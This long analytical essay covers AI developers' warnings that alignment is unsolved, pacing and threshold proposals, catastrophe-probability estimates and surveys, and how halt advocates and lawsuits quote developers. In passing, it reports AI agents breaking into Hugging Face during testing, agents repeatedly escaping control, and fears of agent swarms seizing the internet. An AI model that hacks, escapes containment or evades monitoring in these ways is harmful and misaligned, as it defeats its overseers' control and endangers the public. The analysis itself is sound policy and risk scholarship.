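Paul Christiano, who wrote an influential 2016 paper on AI safety with Amodei, announced that week that he was joining OpenAI's nonprofit safety team. He warned of a "meaningful risk" of catastrophic and irreversible loss of control "in the very near term." Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026) notes that he had long expected AI to develop fairly gradually and people to make it safe. That makes his warning more informative than one from a lifelong pessimist.

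### Amodei asks for slower progress

Four days after Coxon resigned, Amodei (2026) published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He had written about AI's dangers for years while arguing that a careful company could build the technology safely and succeed commercially. He now thought care was not enough, and wrote, "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models."

He had been convinced partly by a drastic speedup in AI progress since about the summer, which came mainly from AI systems helping to build the next generation. He thought this process, if left unchecked, could outrun people's ability to understand and control the results, and he wanted labs to pursue it "very carefully, if at all."

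Amodei's other reason was the Hugging Face break-in. Nobody was hurt and the economic damage was small, but he argued that a more capable swarm of agents with a similar level of misalignment could have caused a catastrophe. He worried that in 6 to 12 months such a swarm might be able to take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He considered it a mistake to treat the break-in as one company's failure, since Anthropic and others had had similar but less severe incidents.

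This argument applies even without superintelligence, as long as capabilities rise while alignment stays about where it is. The timescale is much less well supported, and Amodei offers it as a worry rather than a calculated estimate.

He also said he had not wanted a pause in 2023 because the models of that time could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone very well, so researchers would have learned little from extra time with them. He compared it to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models misbehave in ways researchers can investigate, and he believed that an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. If he is right, unsolved alignment was a poor reason to pause in 2023 but is a much better one now, because researchers could put the extra time to use.

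His proposal has three steps, which labs and governments need not take strictly in order:

1. Each frontier lab gives outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's, so that they can check its safety practices, report incidents and help assess its training methods as well as its finished models. Anthropic committed itself to this immediately. Constantin (2026), in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*, reports that the evaluators would get desks, badges, company laptops and the right to publish what they found.
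2. Labs in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Because competition law makes some such agreements risky, Amodei asked Washington for a narrow waiver that would let rivals talk about safety.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as that is possible and they can verify compliance.

Amodei had the power to promise only the evaluators. He also said that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress," and he thought democracies could slow down only as much as their lead over China allowed.

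### Three endorsements

Within nine hours, the heads of three competing AI efforts had publicly endorsed the essay. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, lists the endorsements by hour. They vary considerably in what they commit anyone to.

Elon Musk, who runs SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), was the first to agree, saying "Dario is right." His agreement was a surprise because he had stayed out of earlier industry-wide calls for a slowdown, but he made no promises.

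Altman went furthest. He agreed on the need to "pace the frontier" and said OpenAI would match the commitment on evaluators. In an interview released the same day, he said OpenAI would not go public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do. He expected the shift towards safety to have downsides, but thought it worthwhile to maintain confidence that American companies were developing AI responsibly, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development* (2026). In November, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, though Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, argues that their access falls short of what Altman pledged.

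Demis Hassabis, the co-founder and chair of Google DeepMind, was the most careful. He wrote that the essay "points towards the right path forward" but that the details needed working through. He did not commit Google to evaluators or to a slower pace.

None of the three said in these posts what he thought was unsolved. A campaigner can cite the posts as support for slowing down, but they are poor evidence that nobody knows how to align a superintelligence. Pachocki's and Hubinger's statements are much better evidence of that.

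### OpenAI's proposed limits

On 30 November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed something closer to a conditional halt. They wrote that OpenAI "would rather never build superintelligence" than build it in a way that made humanity lose control of its future, and that every frontier lab should be willing to make the same commitment. According to Constantin (2026), *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, labs would agree on a series of thresholds for how capable AI may become relative to people, and a lab would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each one. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved and human abilities grew.

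OpenAI suggested measuring capability by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. The first threshold would depend on whether people could still monitor what models do, an ability Pachocki had said was diminishing.

On paper, this rule would require a lab without good enough safeguards to stop at the threshold. OpenAI made no such promise in 2023. But Altman and Brockman did not say where the first threshold should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a lab that ignored it. Without a number, nobody can tell whether the rule would stop a model due next year or one decades away.

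### From superintelligence to the next models

In 2023, OpenAI was worried about a system it thought might arrive within the decade. By September 2026, Pachocki was writing about how much longer labs could responsibly keep scaling at full speed, and Amodei about what agents might do within a year. The main exception is Hubinger, whose statement was still about superintelligence.

The later warnings are better evidence in some respects, because developers know far more about the models they are training than about a hypothetical superintelligence, and outsiders will find out fairly soon whether the warnings were accurate. But a problem with the next models may call for a smaller remedy than a halt. If monitoring is weakening, a lab might reasonably spend six months repairing it and then continue.

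This fits what the leaders asked for, which was nearly always pacing. No company leader in this record asked for development to stop now. Favaro and Clark mentioned a temporary pause as a future option, and Altman and Brockman's thresholds could amount to a halt if set low enough.

| Speaker | Date | Said to be unsolved | Asked for |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (Sutskever and Leike) | July 2023 | Steering or controlling a superintelligence | Researchers to join the effort |
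| OpenAI | November 2025 | Robust alignment and control of superintelligence | Shared standards and public oversight |
| Anthropic (Favaro and Clark) | June 2026 | How to keep AI aligned if it builds its own successors | The option to slow or pause, with verification |
| Lab employees | July 2026 | How to pace development across the frontier | US support for developing the tools |
| Pachocki, OpenAI | 6 September 2026 | Alignment and monitoring good enough for continued full-speed scaling | Voluntary slowdowns, enforced standards, international coordination |
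| Coxon, formerly Anthropic | 8 September 2026 | Control of self-improving AI | Lab staff to rethink their work |
| Hubinger, Anthropic | 8 September 2026 | A plan for aligning superintelligence | No request in his reply |
| Amodei, Anthropic | 12 September 2026 | How to keep control as AI speeds up its own development | Pacing, starting with outside evaluators |
| Musk, Altman and Hassabis | 12 September 2026 | Not specified in their posts | Pacing; only Altman matched the evaluator pledge |
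| Altman and Brockman, OpenAI | 30 November 2026 | Safeguards for AI far more capable than people | Shared capability limits, with safeguards shown before each step |

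## What do the developers' estimates of catastrophe mean?

The heads of three frontier labs signed a one-sentence statement about extinction five weeks before OpenAI admitted in July 2023 that it could not control a superintelligence. They agreed that mitigating "the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside other large risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) names Altman, Hassabis and Amodei among the signatories, along with Sutskever and the Turing Award winners Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, but no leader of Meta signed.

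The sentence contains no probability, date or call for a halt. DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) reports that the Center for AI Safety, the nonprofit that published it, wanted to help people voice concerns about the most severe risks and to "open up discussion". Someone who thinks extinction very unlikely could still sign it, because even a small chance of losing everyone might deserve priority. *Sources for “You have no idea how terrified AI scientists actually are”*, a list compiled by campaigners, quotes Bengio as saying in 2023 that a 0.1% chance would worry him enough to spend the rest of his life trying to prevent it.

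People use catastrophe estimates to judge the size of the risk. A catastrophe estimate, informally called p(doom), is a person's stated probability that AI will cause human extinction or a comparable disaster.

### Who gave which number

Lab leaders and staff have mostly given their estimates in interviews or on social media. None of the speakers below said whether their estimate assumed that governments and labs would carry on as they were.

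| Speaker | Date | Figure | Outcome | Period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shane Legg, now chief AGI scientist at Google DeepMind | 2011 | 5% to 50% | Human extinction | Within a year of human-level AI |
| Amodei, Anthropic | July 2023 | "maybe 10% or 20%" | "this will go wrong" | None given |
| Leike, then at OpenAI | 2023 | More than 10%, less than 90% | Not defined in the quotation | None given |
| Amodei, Anthropic | September 2025 | 25% | Things go "really, really badly" | None given |
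| Hubinger, Anthropic | September 2026 | More than 10% | AI kills all humans | The next decade |

Amodei gave his 2023 figure when Fortune (2023) asked whether he was an optimist or a pessimist, and he began by saying that things would probably go really well. Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025) reports that when an interviewer asked for his p(doom) two years later, he said he hated the term, then gave 25%, with a 75% chance that things go "really, really well". These figures add up to 100%, but he presumably doesn't rule out a future that is merely all right. He seems to mean that he is hopeful but seriously worried, and it would be a mistake to read much into the rise from 10% or 20%.

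Hubinger was more exact, although he gave a minimum rather than a best guess in his post, which Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) reproduces. The CBS News headline *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* (2026) leaves out the decade he gave as a time limit.

In 2025, an account on X presented Legg's estimate as a current forecast by Google's chief AGI scientist, with a 50% chance of AGI within three years and then a 5% to 50% chance of extinction one year later. According to another post in the campaigners' source list, he said this in 2011, before any of today's models existed. His estimate also applied only if someone built human-level AI. Leike gave his range on a podcast, and it is so wide that it barely counts as an estimate, though he did rule out a negligible risk.

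The figures for Musk are too imprecise to compare with the others. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) says he has put the risk as high as 20%, while the campaigners' list gives 20% to 30%, taken from a Future of Life Institute post describing his view. Neither quotes him giving the number. Axios did quote him in 2025 saying that AI would most likely be good.

Altman and Hassabis signed the extinction statement, but Axios' 2026 round-up of published odds includes no figure from either of them. In 2023 Altman described the bad case as "lights-out for all of us" without saying how likely it was. Jason Wolfe, who works at OpenAI, acknowledged in September 2026 that he didn't know his probability of literal extinction, but wrote that humanity would be "quite lucky" to find a safe path at the current pace.

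### Why the numbers can't be averaged

Suppose Hubinger's figure were exactly 10% over ten years, and the risk were the same every year. The yearly risk, *p*, would then satisfy:

(1 − *p*)¹⁰ = 0.9, so *p* = 1 − 0.9^(1/10) ≈ 0.0105

That is about 1.05% a year. If the risk stayed at that level for 27 years, the total would reach 25%, which is Amodei's number. So the two men might hold much the same view, or Amodei might be far more worried or far less, depending on a period that he never gave. (This also ignores the fact that they were talking about different outcomes.)

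An estimate of 10% "ever" gives no annual rate. Spread evenly over 20 years, it comes to about 0.53% a year, and over a century to about 0.11%. The yearly risk can't stay constant for ever, because any fixed yearly risk eventually adds up to near certainty. Someone who says "10% ever" must expect the danger to pass, perhaps because people solve alignment or decide not to build superintelligence.

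The constant rate is only a simplifying assumption. People who worry about superintelligence usually expect most of the danger around the time it arrives, so a ten-year estimate is a poor guide to the risk next year.

The outcomes these estimates cover vary as much as the periods. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a panel of 272 experts gave 18 of 24 AI risks more than a 10% chance of catastrophic results by 2030. Their examples of a catastrophe were more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. A very large cyberattack might meet the financial threshold without killing anyone. Hubinger's estimate was also "more than 10%", but it was for the death of everyone on Earth.

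A third difficulty is that an estimate depends on what the speaker assumes people will do about the danger. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in 2025 that he was optimistic about the p(doom) scenarios but that "the underlying risk is actually pretty high." These remarks are consistent if he expects people to respond to the danger. But then his optimism depends on that response, so it can't be a reason not to respond. Paul Christiano's September 2026 warning was explicitly conditional. According to Axios, he expects people to "permanently lose control" of superintelligence if they build it without more robust alignment. That could be true even if the overall chance of catastrophe were small, because people might not build it.

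Two people can also give the same estimate while holding opposite views of alignment. Suppose a researcher thinks there is an 80% chance of superintelligence within ten years and a one-in-eight chance that it would then kill everyone, so her estimate is 10%. Her colleague puts the chance of superintelligence at one in eight and the chance that it would then kill everyone at 80%, so he also says 10%. She thinks alignment will probably be solved in time, while he thinks it probably won't. Averaging their estimates would hide the disagreement that matters most to the argument for a halt.

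### What surveys of researchers add

Surveys avoid some of these problems because everyone answers the same questions. They also reach people who don't work at frontier labs. The most useful is *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues. In October 2023, they wrote to about 20,000 researchers who had recently published in six leading AI conferences and journals, and got 2,778 responses, a response rate of 15%.

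Each participant received one of three questions about extinction. Nearly all participants also divided 100% probability among five possible long-run outcomes of machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people. The outcomes ranged from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)".

| What the question asked about | Answers | Median | Share giving at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
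| AI advances causing extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 47% |
| Human inability to control advanced AI causing the same outcome | 661 | 10% | 51% |
| AI advances causing the same outcome within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 41% |
| An "extremely bad" long-run outcome, assuming such machines exist | 2,704 | 5% | 38% |

The median estimate of the chance that AI causes extinction or disempowerment through loss of control was twice the median for AI causing either in any way. These answers are inconsistent, because one cause can't be more likely than all causes together. Naming a cause may have made the outcome easier to imagine. The answers differed less than the medians, though. The share giving at least 10% rose only from 47% to 51%, but because this took it past half, the median moved from 5% to 10%, both popular round numbers.

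The question format also affected the answers. When participants had to divide 100% among five outcomes, they gave the worst one a mean of 9%, compared with 16.2% for the plain question about AI advances. The first question assumed that the machines exist, which should, if anything, have raised its mean.

The answers also varied widely around the median of 5%. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, reexamined the answers to the plain question and found that the middle 90% ranged from 0% to 70%. The mean was 16%, about three times the median, because a minority gave very high numbers. Campaigners and critics can therefore quote different figures from the survey and both be reporting it correctly.

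The survey's response rate was 15%, so worried researchers may have been more likely to take part. Katja Grace, who leads the survey, responds to this concern in AI Impacts' *FAQ*. Her team paid participants, and the invitation described the topic only as the future of AI progress. About 95% of those who started the survey finished it, so few people quit over the questions about extinction. Those who had thought little or very little about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines gave the same median of 5%. Some bias is still possible, but the result is hard to attribute to a few committed activists.

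Grace is less sure what the participants had in mind. The questions combined extinction with "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", and she sees some evidence that participants put little of their probability on literal extinction. Others tend to leave out that qualification when they repeat the result. For example, Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, summarised the 2022 round as a 5% to 10% chance that AI "will literally kill us all".

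In 2023, 68% of the participants thought good outcomes from highly capable AI were more likely than bad ones, and 55% thought people's concerns about future risks were due largely or almost entirely to misunderstandings of AI research. When asked what pace of progress would make them most optimistic, 35% chose slower and 39% chose faster. Many of the people who gave a 5% or 10% chance of something like extinction evidently didn't conclude that AI should slow down.

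Opinion may have shifted since 2023. According to *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026), over half of the 1,580 researchers in the 2024 round gave at least a 10% chance of extinction or similar disempowerment. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports on a newer survey in which more than half favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. That question differed from the one in 2023, so the result is only loosely comparable with the earlier 35%.

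These surveys show that estimates similar to the developers' are common among people who don't run AI companies. But the estimates vary greatly depending on who is asked. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes an audience at Harvard that answered a close adaptation of the plain question before the event. Their median was around 50%, ten times the researchers'. They had chosen to attend a talk on the subject, and the organisers had added the word "unimpeded" to the question, which may have led some people to imagine AI development without any safeguards.

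### Forecasters with lower numbers

Superforecasters, people who have done unusually well at forecasting short-run events, have put the risk much lower. In a 2022 tournament that also included subject specialists, the superforecasters' median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 0.38%, and the AI experts' was 3%. Both figures are for extinction alone, so part of the gap between them and the 5% in the researcher survey may come from differences in the questions asked.

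Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that the two sides argued for four months, with incentives to share their best arguments, and that neither materially changed the other's mind. This is a reason to doubt that more discussion will produce an agreed number.

The estimate from Metaculus, a public forecasting platform, falls in between. As of March 2026, its mean estimate for extinction or near-extinction by 2100 from all causes was 5%, including about 3 percentage points from AI, according to *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025). In 2020, the philosopher Toby Ord estimated the risk from all causes at about 17%, including 10 points from AI.

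The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* checks the tournament's shorter-range predictions on 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025. It finds that superforecasters and specialists did about equally well overall. Both groups significantly underestimated AI models' scores on tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading. According to the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the superforecasters underestimated AI progress the most.

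That weakens the 0.38% estimate to the extent that it depended on slow progress. A superforecaster who doubted that anyone would build superintelligence this century had little reason to fear it, and should probably be more worried now. But someone who underestimated how fast AI improves could still be right that it won't kill everyone. The record doesn't prove the specialists right either, since they also underestimated progress, though by less, and predicting test scores is very different from predicting extinction.

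### What sort of number this is

When a weather forecaster gives a 10% chance of rain on a thousand days and it rains on about a hundred of them, her record gives the 10% a definite meaning. Nobody can build up such a record on human extinction. An engineer estimating the risk of a reactor accident has no record of that exact accident either, but can combine the known failure rates of valves and pumps in a model that other engineers accept. There is no accepted model of how an unaligned superintelligence would behave.

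A catastrophe estimate is therefore a judgement, and much of it depends on how the person pictures AI. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) contrasts the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who puts the risk at 99%, with Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio and puts it at effectively zero. The paper's survey found that one camp sees AI as a controllable tool and another sees it as an uncontrollable agent, and that many experts knew little about basic AI safety ideas. Learning more might make those experts worry more, but people who already worry are also more likely to study the subject, so the finding doesn't show which camp is right.

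Even one person's estimate can change a lot. Hinton said in 2024 that he thought the risk was more than 50%, and in September 2026 that 10% was a reasonable estimate. He may have been answering slightly different questions, but that would also be a reason not to treat either number as a measurement.

The most striking evidence of false precision comes from the general public. In research by Karger's team, college graduates gave estimates of AI's existential risk nearly a million times lower when the question included examples of rare events, such as the 1-in-300,000 chance of dying from lightning. If adding such examples could shift developers' answers even a hundredth as far, the difference between Amodei's 25% and Hubinger's 10% would be meaningless. Grace doubts that it could, because to her knowledge the effect has been found only once, and researchers who had thought most about AI's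 effects gave similar or slightly higher numbers than the rest. Someone who believed the risk was one in a million would also be more likely to round it to 0% or 1% than to 5%.

Repetition may also create an appearance of agreement. When Kauk put the survey question to 241 AI models, their median answer was 10%, and their answers varied only a fifth as much as the researchers'. He thinks the models were probably repeating what people have written, including the polls. People at frontier labs read the same polls and each other's posts, so their estimates may be less independent than they look. According to Axios, a p(doom) of 10% inside a lab can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty. The public is more likely to interpret it as something like an aircraft's failure rate.

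Words can convey less than numbers about how likely someone thinks a catastrophe is. Pichai's "pretty high" and Christiano's "meaningful risk" could each mean 2% or 40%. A number at least lets other people see roughly how worried someone is and ask why. Grace gives two further reasons to collect such guesses. The surveys disproved the earlier assumption that nobody working in AI was worried about extinction. Governments also can't avoid guessing, because a decision to regulate AI or leave it alone already depends on some view of the risk, even if nobody states it.

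Each side of this dispute is right about a different use of the estimates. They are good evidence that many well-informed people, inside and outside the labs, would not call the risk negligible, but they are too imprecise for anything that depends on whether the true figure is 5% or 15%, such as a precise calculation of how large a risk would warrant a halt. Grace recommends treating the survey results as rough estimates, and says they are often a better reason for urgent further analysis than for acting on the exact numbers.

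## How do advocates of a halt use these statements?

On 12 November 2026, four American nonprofits asked a San Francisco court to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX from developing more capable AI. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) devotes much of its introduction to remarks by the companies' own leaders. The plaintiffs agree with what the companies say about the dangers of their technology, writing, "Unfortunately, Defendants are not wrong."

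Campaigners had been quoting developers in this way since 2023. That March, the open letter calling for a six-month pause cited OpenAI's view that independent review might be important at some point, and argued that this point had come.

Advocates of a halt quote developers to show four things: that alignment is unsolved, that the worry isn't fringe, that developers' conduct contradicts their words, and that harm was foreseeable. A statement has to be true to prove the first, but it can show that a company foresaw a danger even if the company exaggerated it.

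### Proving the premise

In mid-2023, Otto Barten, director of the Existential Risk Observatory, and Joep Meindertsma, founder of PauseAI, published an op-ed calling on governments to ban the training of any model likely to be more capable than GPT-4. They argue that continuing means betting everyone's lives on the labs solving an open scientific problem. As evidence that the problem is open, they cite an OpenAI document on governing superintelligence, which called it an "open research question". They add sarcastically that there is no need to worry because OpenAI says it is putting a lot of effort into the problem.

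Barten and Meindertsma's other quotations are weaker evidence. Richard Ngo, then an alignment researcher at OpenAI, had doubted that developers could secure "every single deployment environment" against a superintelligence. Barten and Meindertsma take this as a sign that the labs expect to lose control and are settling for an AI that acts on its own but shares human values. One employee's doubt is weak support for that conclusion, and OpenAI was still looking for ways of "steering or controlling" a superintelligence that July. They also quote Jaan Tallinn, an investor in Anthropic, who said he had met nobody in the labs who put the risk of the next generation of models "blowing up the planet" below 1%. Tallinn was reporting what unnamed people had told him, and his statement concerns the risk of catastrophe, not the state of alignment research.

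Barten and Meindertsma would let training resume only once regulators were convinced it was safe. Alignment would have to be "decisively solved", as would other problems, such as how to combine the values of people who disagree. OpenAI's admission supports the condition about alignment but has little to do with the other problems.

In its leaflet, PauseAI cites an academic paper, not a lab, for its claim that controlling AI is an unsolved problem. It cites OpenAI for the company's plan to have future AI systems solve alignment, and says that Google DeepMind has published no strategy. PauseAI wants readers to find OpenAI's plan absurd, and doesn't mention the argument for it, which is that people may be able to check research they could not have produced.

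The nonprofits claim in their complaint that the companies know they have "no reliable method to control their AI systems". But most of the remarks quoted in the introduction are about how badly things could go, such as Amodei's 25%, Musk's warning of "civilization destruction" and a Google DeepMind paper on harms that could "permanently destroy humanity". These remarks are much better evidence that AI could cause a catastrophe (step 5 of the argument) than that alignment is unsolved (step 3).

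Hetzscholdt (2026), in *Four nonprofits are suing OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, and SpaceX*, raises a related objection. The plaintiffs also rely on the companies' acknowledgements that they don't fully understand how their models work inside, and he thinks the plaintiffs tend to treat this lack of understanding as an inability to control the models. People use aircraft and medicines whose behaviour nobody can predict with complete certainty. He still finds the evidence of real control problems substantial. The objection doesn't apply to Hubinger's statement that Anthropic has no plan for aligning superintelligence, because that statement is about alignment, not understanding.

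### Answering the charge that the worry is fringe

When a campaigner says that AI might kill everyone, some listeners will think of science fiction. PauseAI responds in the leaflet by listing people who have given the same warning, from Hinton and Bengio to "the CEOs of every major AI company", and says that ignoring them would be "stunningly reckless". The list answers the science fiction objection if the people on it are well informed and sincerely worried, even though they could still be wrong. PauseAI admits that there is no complete consensus and names Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, as a dissenter. But the claim about "every major AI company" is exaggerated, because the leaflet cites the 2023 extinction statement, which no leader of Meta signed.

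MIRI makes similar use of the extinction statement. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast et al., 2025) points out that the signatories included the three most cited living AI scientists, Hinton, Bengio and Sutskever.

Events in September 2026 made this much easier for campaigners. Coxon's resignation post drew over 110 million views, according to Axios, and senior staff at the labs publicly agreed with him. Within a week, Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's co-author on the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, was arguing that a position close to his own had become mainstream among AI researchers. *How to Stop AI From Killing Humanity* (Soares, 2026) describes the mainstream view as "at least a 10% chance of human extinction if we rush to build superintelligence". It calls this a "slightly weaker version" of Soares's own view that everyone will most likely die if anybody builds smarter-than-human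 AI with anything like current techniques.

The difference is larger than "slightly" suggests. Someone who puts the risk at 10% thinks humanity has a 90% chance of surviving. That person and Soares might still support the same policy, since most people would find a 10% chance of extinction intolerable. But Soares can't use the popularity of the 10% figure to show that researchers share his view of how hard the problem is.

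His condition about rushing to build superintelligence does fit what Hubinger said. According to TechSpot, Hubinger considered the risk from current models low but worried about superintelligence arising from recursive self-improvement. A campaigner can therefore quote Hubinger to support stopping the development of new models, but not withdrawing those already in use.

### Words and conduct

Soares also asks why companies that are so worried don't just stop. In Axios's summary, the labs reply that governments, rivals and outside institutions should impose restraint on the whole field. Campaigners tend to find this unconvincing from people who are trying to build the thing they fear.

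Advocates' favourite quotation is Altman's 2015 remark that AI would most likely lead to the end of the world, but there would be great companies in the meantime. The nonprofits quote it in their complaint, and it also appears in *Sources for “You have no idea how terrified AI scientists actually are”*, the source list for a campaign video. Altman was probably at least half joking. The remark is effective because it puts the danger and the business motive in one sentence.

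Truthdig's *The Madness of the Race to Build Artificial General Intelligence* makes a version of the argument that works even for people who doubt the danger. In its analogy, a neighbour named Tom says that his chemistry experiments could kill everyone in the building. The essay argues that his statement is reason enough to call the emergency services, even for someone who suspects he is lying. The essayist is sceptical that AI will kill everyone, but thinks that the companies' warnings justify alarm.

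This seems right as far as it goes, but the police would first find out what Tom had in his flat. They would stop him if they found nerve agents and leave if they found baking soda. So the analogy is a good argument for immediate inspection with the power to halt the work. It supports an immediate halt only if inspectors cannot reliably tell how dangerous the work is, which is roughly what Pachocki fears may happen as monitoring weakens.

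Some campaigners accuse governments of inconsistency. In CryptoSlate's *‘People deserve to know this threat is coming’*, a campaigner named Max contrasts the extinction statement's call for a "global priority" with American and British AI policy, which he describes as building as fast as possible to win the race.

Campaigners also complain about what developers have failed to admit. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer*, Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026) write that OpenAI was only partly open about the Hugging Face attack at the end of July, and that the public learned in August that things were much worse than the first announcements implied. This complaint is in some tension with presenting developers as frank witnesses, though a company can easily be candid about a danger years away while being guarded about what its agents did last month.

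### Showing that harm was foreseeable

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. In his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, he argues that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI knew the models were dangerous and tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight.

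California Attorney General Rob Bonta uses OpenAI's own public statements against it. He says the company knew of the danger of AI-powered cyberattacks because it had warned about them for nearly a decade. Over the same period, it assured the public that it monitored its models closely and tested them in secure sandboxes, computing environments meant to be cut off from the outside world. Bonta argues that these assurances were misleading, and Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026) lists deceptive safety claims among his main accusations.

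He also quotes a warning of a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term", and attributes it to current and former OpenAI employees. The words match Paul Christiano's warning that September. They date from about two months after the attack, so they can't show what OpenAI knew beforehand, but they are better evidence that the danger continues.

Bonta also says OpenAI admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. This claim may be more damaging, and it is hard to dismiss as publicity because OpenAI was answering an investigator about things that had already happened. However, "lost control" may be Bonta's phrase rather than the company's, and the cases could range from trivial incidents to serious break-ins.

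In August, a group of state attorneys general had already used OpenAI's account of the test as evidence against the company in their *MultiState Letter to OpenAI re Hugging Face* (2026). They quoted its description of agents running without the "production classifiers" that normally stop models from attempting high-risk hacking. They wrote that OpenAI's "inability or unwillingness" to make its products safe put their states at imminent risk.

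Bonta's case is of limited use to advocates of a halt. He asks for an injunction, penalties and an end to the danger, and says that AI has great potential if companies develop it safely. He rejects the description of the attack as a case of "rogue" AI, which he associates with science fiction and OpenAI's "self-serving" statements, and blames a culture that puts growth ahead of safety. If he is right, better containment and monitoring might have prevented the attack, which supports regulating how labs test their models. To argue for a halt, a campaigner would have to add that no containment will hold once models become capable enough.

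The nonprofits do ask for a halt, and they too argue that the companies know the risks they are taking. They cite a document that Anthropic filed two days before the lawsuit, as part of its stock market flotation. In it, Anthropic warned investors that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

Lawsuits like these could make future admissions rarer, because a company's lawyers may reasonably conclude that its executives should say less about catastrophe. Campaigners and regulators would then have less evidence to use.

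The main texts differ in what they take from developers and what they ask for:

| Text | Developers' statements or positions cited | Main step supported | Demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| PauseAI leaflet | Lab leaders' signatures on the extinction statement; OpenAI's plan to use future AI | Alignment is unsolved (3); catastrophe (5) | A worldwide pause |
| Barten and Meindertsma | OpenAI, Ngo | Alignment is unsolved (3) | No training beyond GPT-4's level until alignment and other problems are solved |
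| Bensinger and colleagues | The labs' stated goal; the extinction statement | Labs are trying to build it (4); catastrophe (5) | An aggressive policy response |
| Soares | Recent warnings and resignations by lab staff | Catastrophe (5) | An end to the race |
| Irreplaceable Education Fund and others | Altman, Amodei, Musk, Zuckerberg, Google DeepMind, Anthropic's filing | Catastrophe (5) | A court order against more capable systems |
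| California Attorney General | OpenAI's warnings and assurances; staff | None directly; used to show foreseeability | Safeguards and penalties, not a halt |

According to Hetzscholdt, the order the nonprofits want would ban the companies from developing or deploying anything more capable than the most advanced systems they have on the day of filing. It would also ban the use of AI to direct or autonomously carry out research to make AI more capable. Existing models could stay in use, which fits Hubinger's view of where the danger lies.

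### What the quotations leave out

Barten and Meindertsma quote OpenAI accurately but apply its words to the problem of getting current neural networks to do what anyone wants. OpenAI was writing about the technical ability to make a superintelligence safe. In the same document, it argued that trying to stop the creation of superintelligence would be risky and difficult, and proposed an international agency that could inspect the most advanced projects. The op-ed does not mention that OpenAI had considered and rejected the halt that Barten and Meindertsma favor.

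In their introduction, the nonprofits quote Amodei's 25% chance that things go "really, really badly" but omit that he also gave a 3 in 4 chance that things go well. Swenson (2026), in *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*, reports both. Readers of the introduction can infer the remaining 75%, but not that Amodei was hopeful about it. The plaintiffs add that the threat he had in mind includes a large-scale biological attack, citing a news report from July 2023, more than two years before he gave the 25% figure. He may well have meant to include such attacks, but if so, his figure is weaker evidence about alignment. This matters less to the plaintiffs than it would to MIRI, since the headline of Public Citizen's *Coalition of Nonprofits Files Landmark Lawsuit to Stop Development of Advanced AI* (2026) is about bioweapons and cyberattacks.

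The treatment of Altman is worse. The nonprofits write that he "prep[s] for survival" because of the risk that AI will attack people. In the 2016 New Yorker profile they cite, he talked first about a lethal synthetic virus, and also mentioned nuclear war. Leaving these out makes his general survivalism look like a response to AI alone. The video's source list also misdates two statements. Altman wrote in February 2015, before OpenAI existed, that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's existence. The list dates this to 2023, when he was running OpenAI and ChatGPT was famous. It also dates Shane Legg's 2011 estimate to 2025. Both errors make an old opinion look like a current insider's warning.

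Much of that list comes from posts on X, some of them by accounts that collect alarming remarks, and a remark can lose its qualifications each time someone retells it. In one entry, an account called AISafetyMemes relays the computer scientist Stuart Russell's report that Hinton thought humanity had perhaps four years left.

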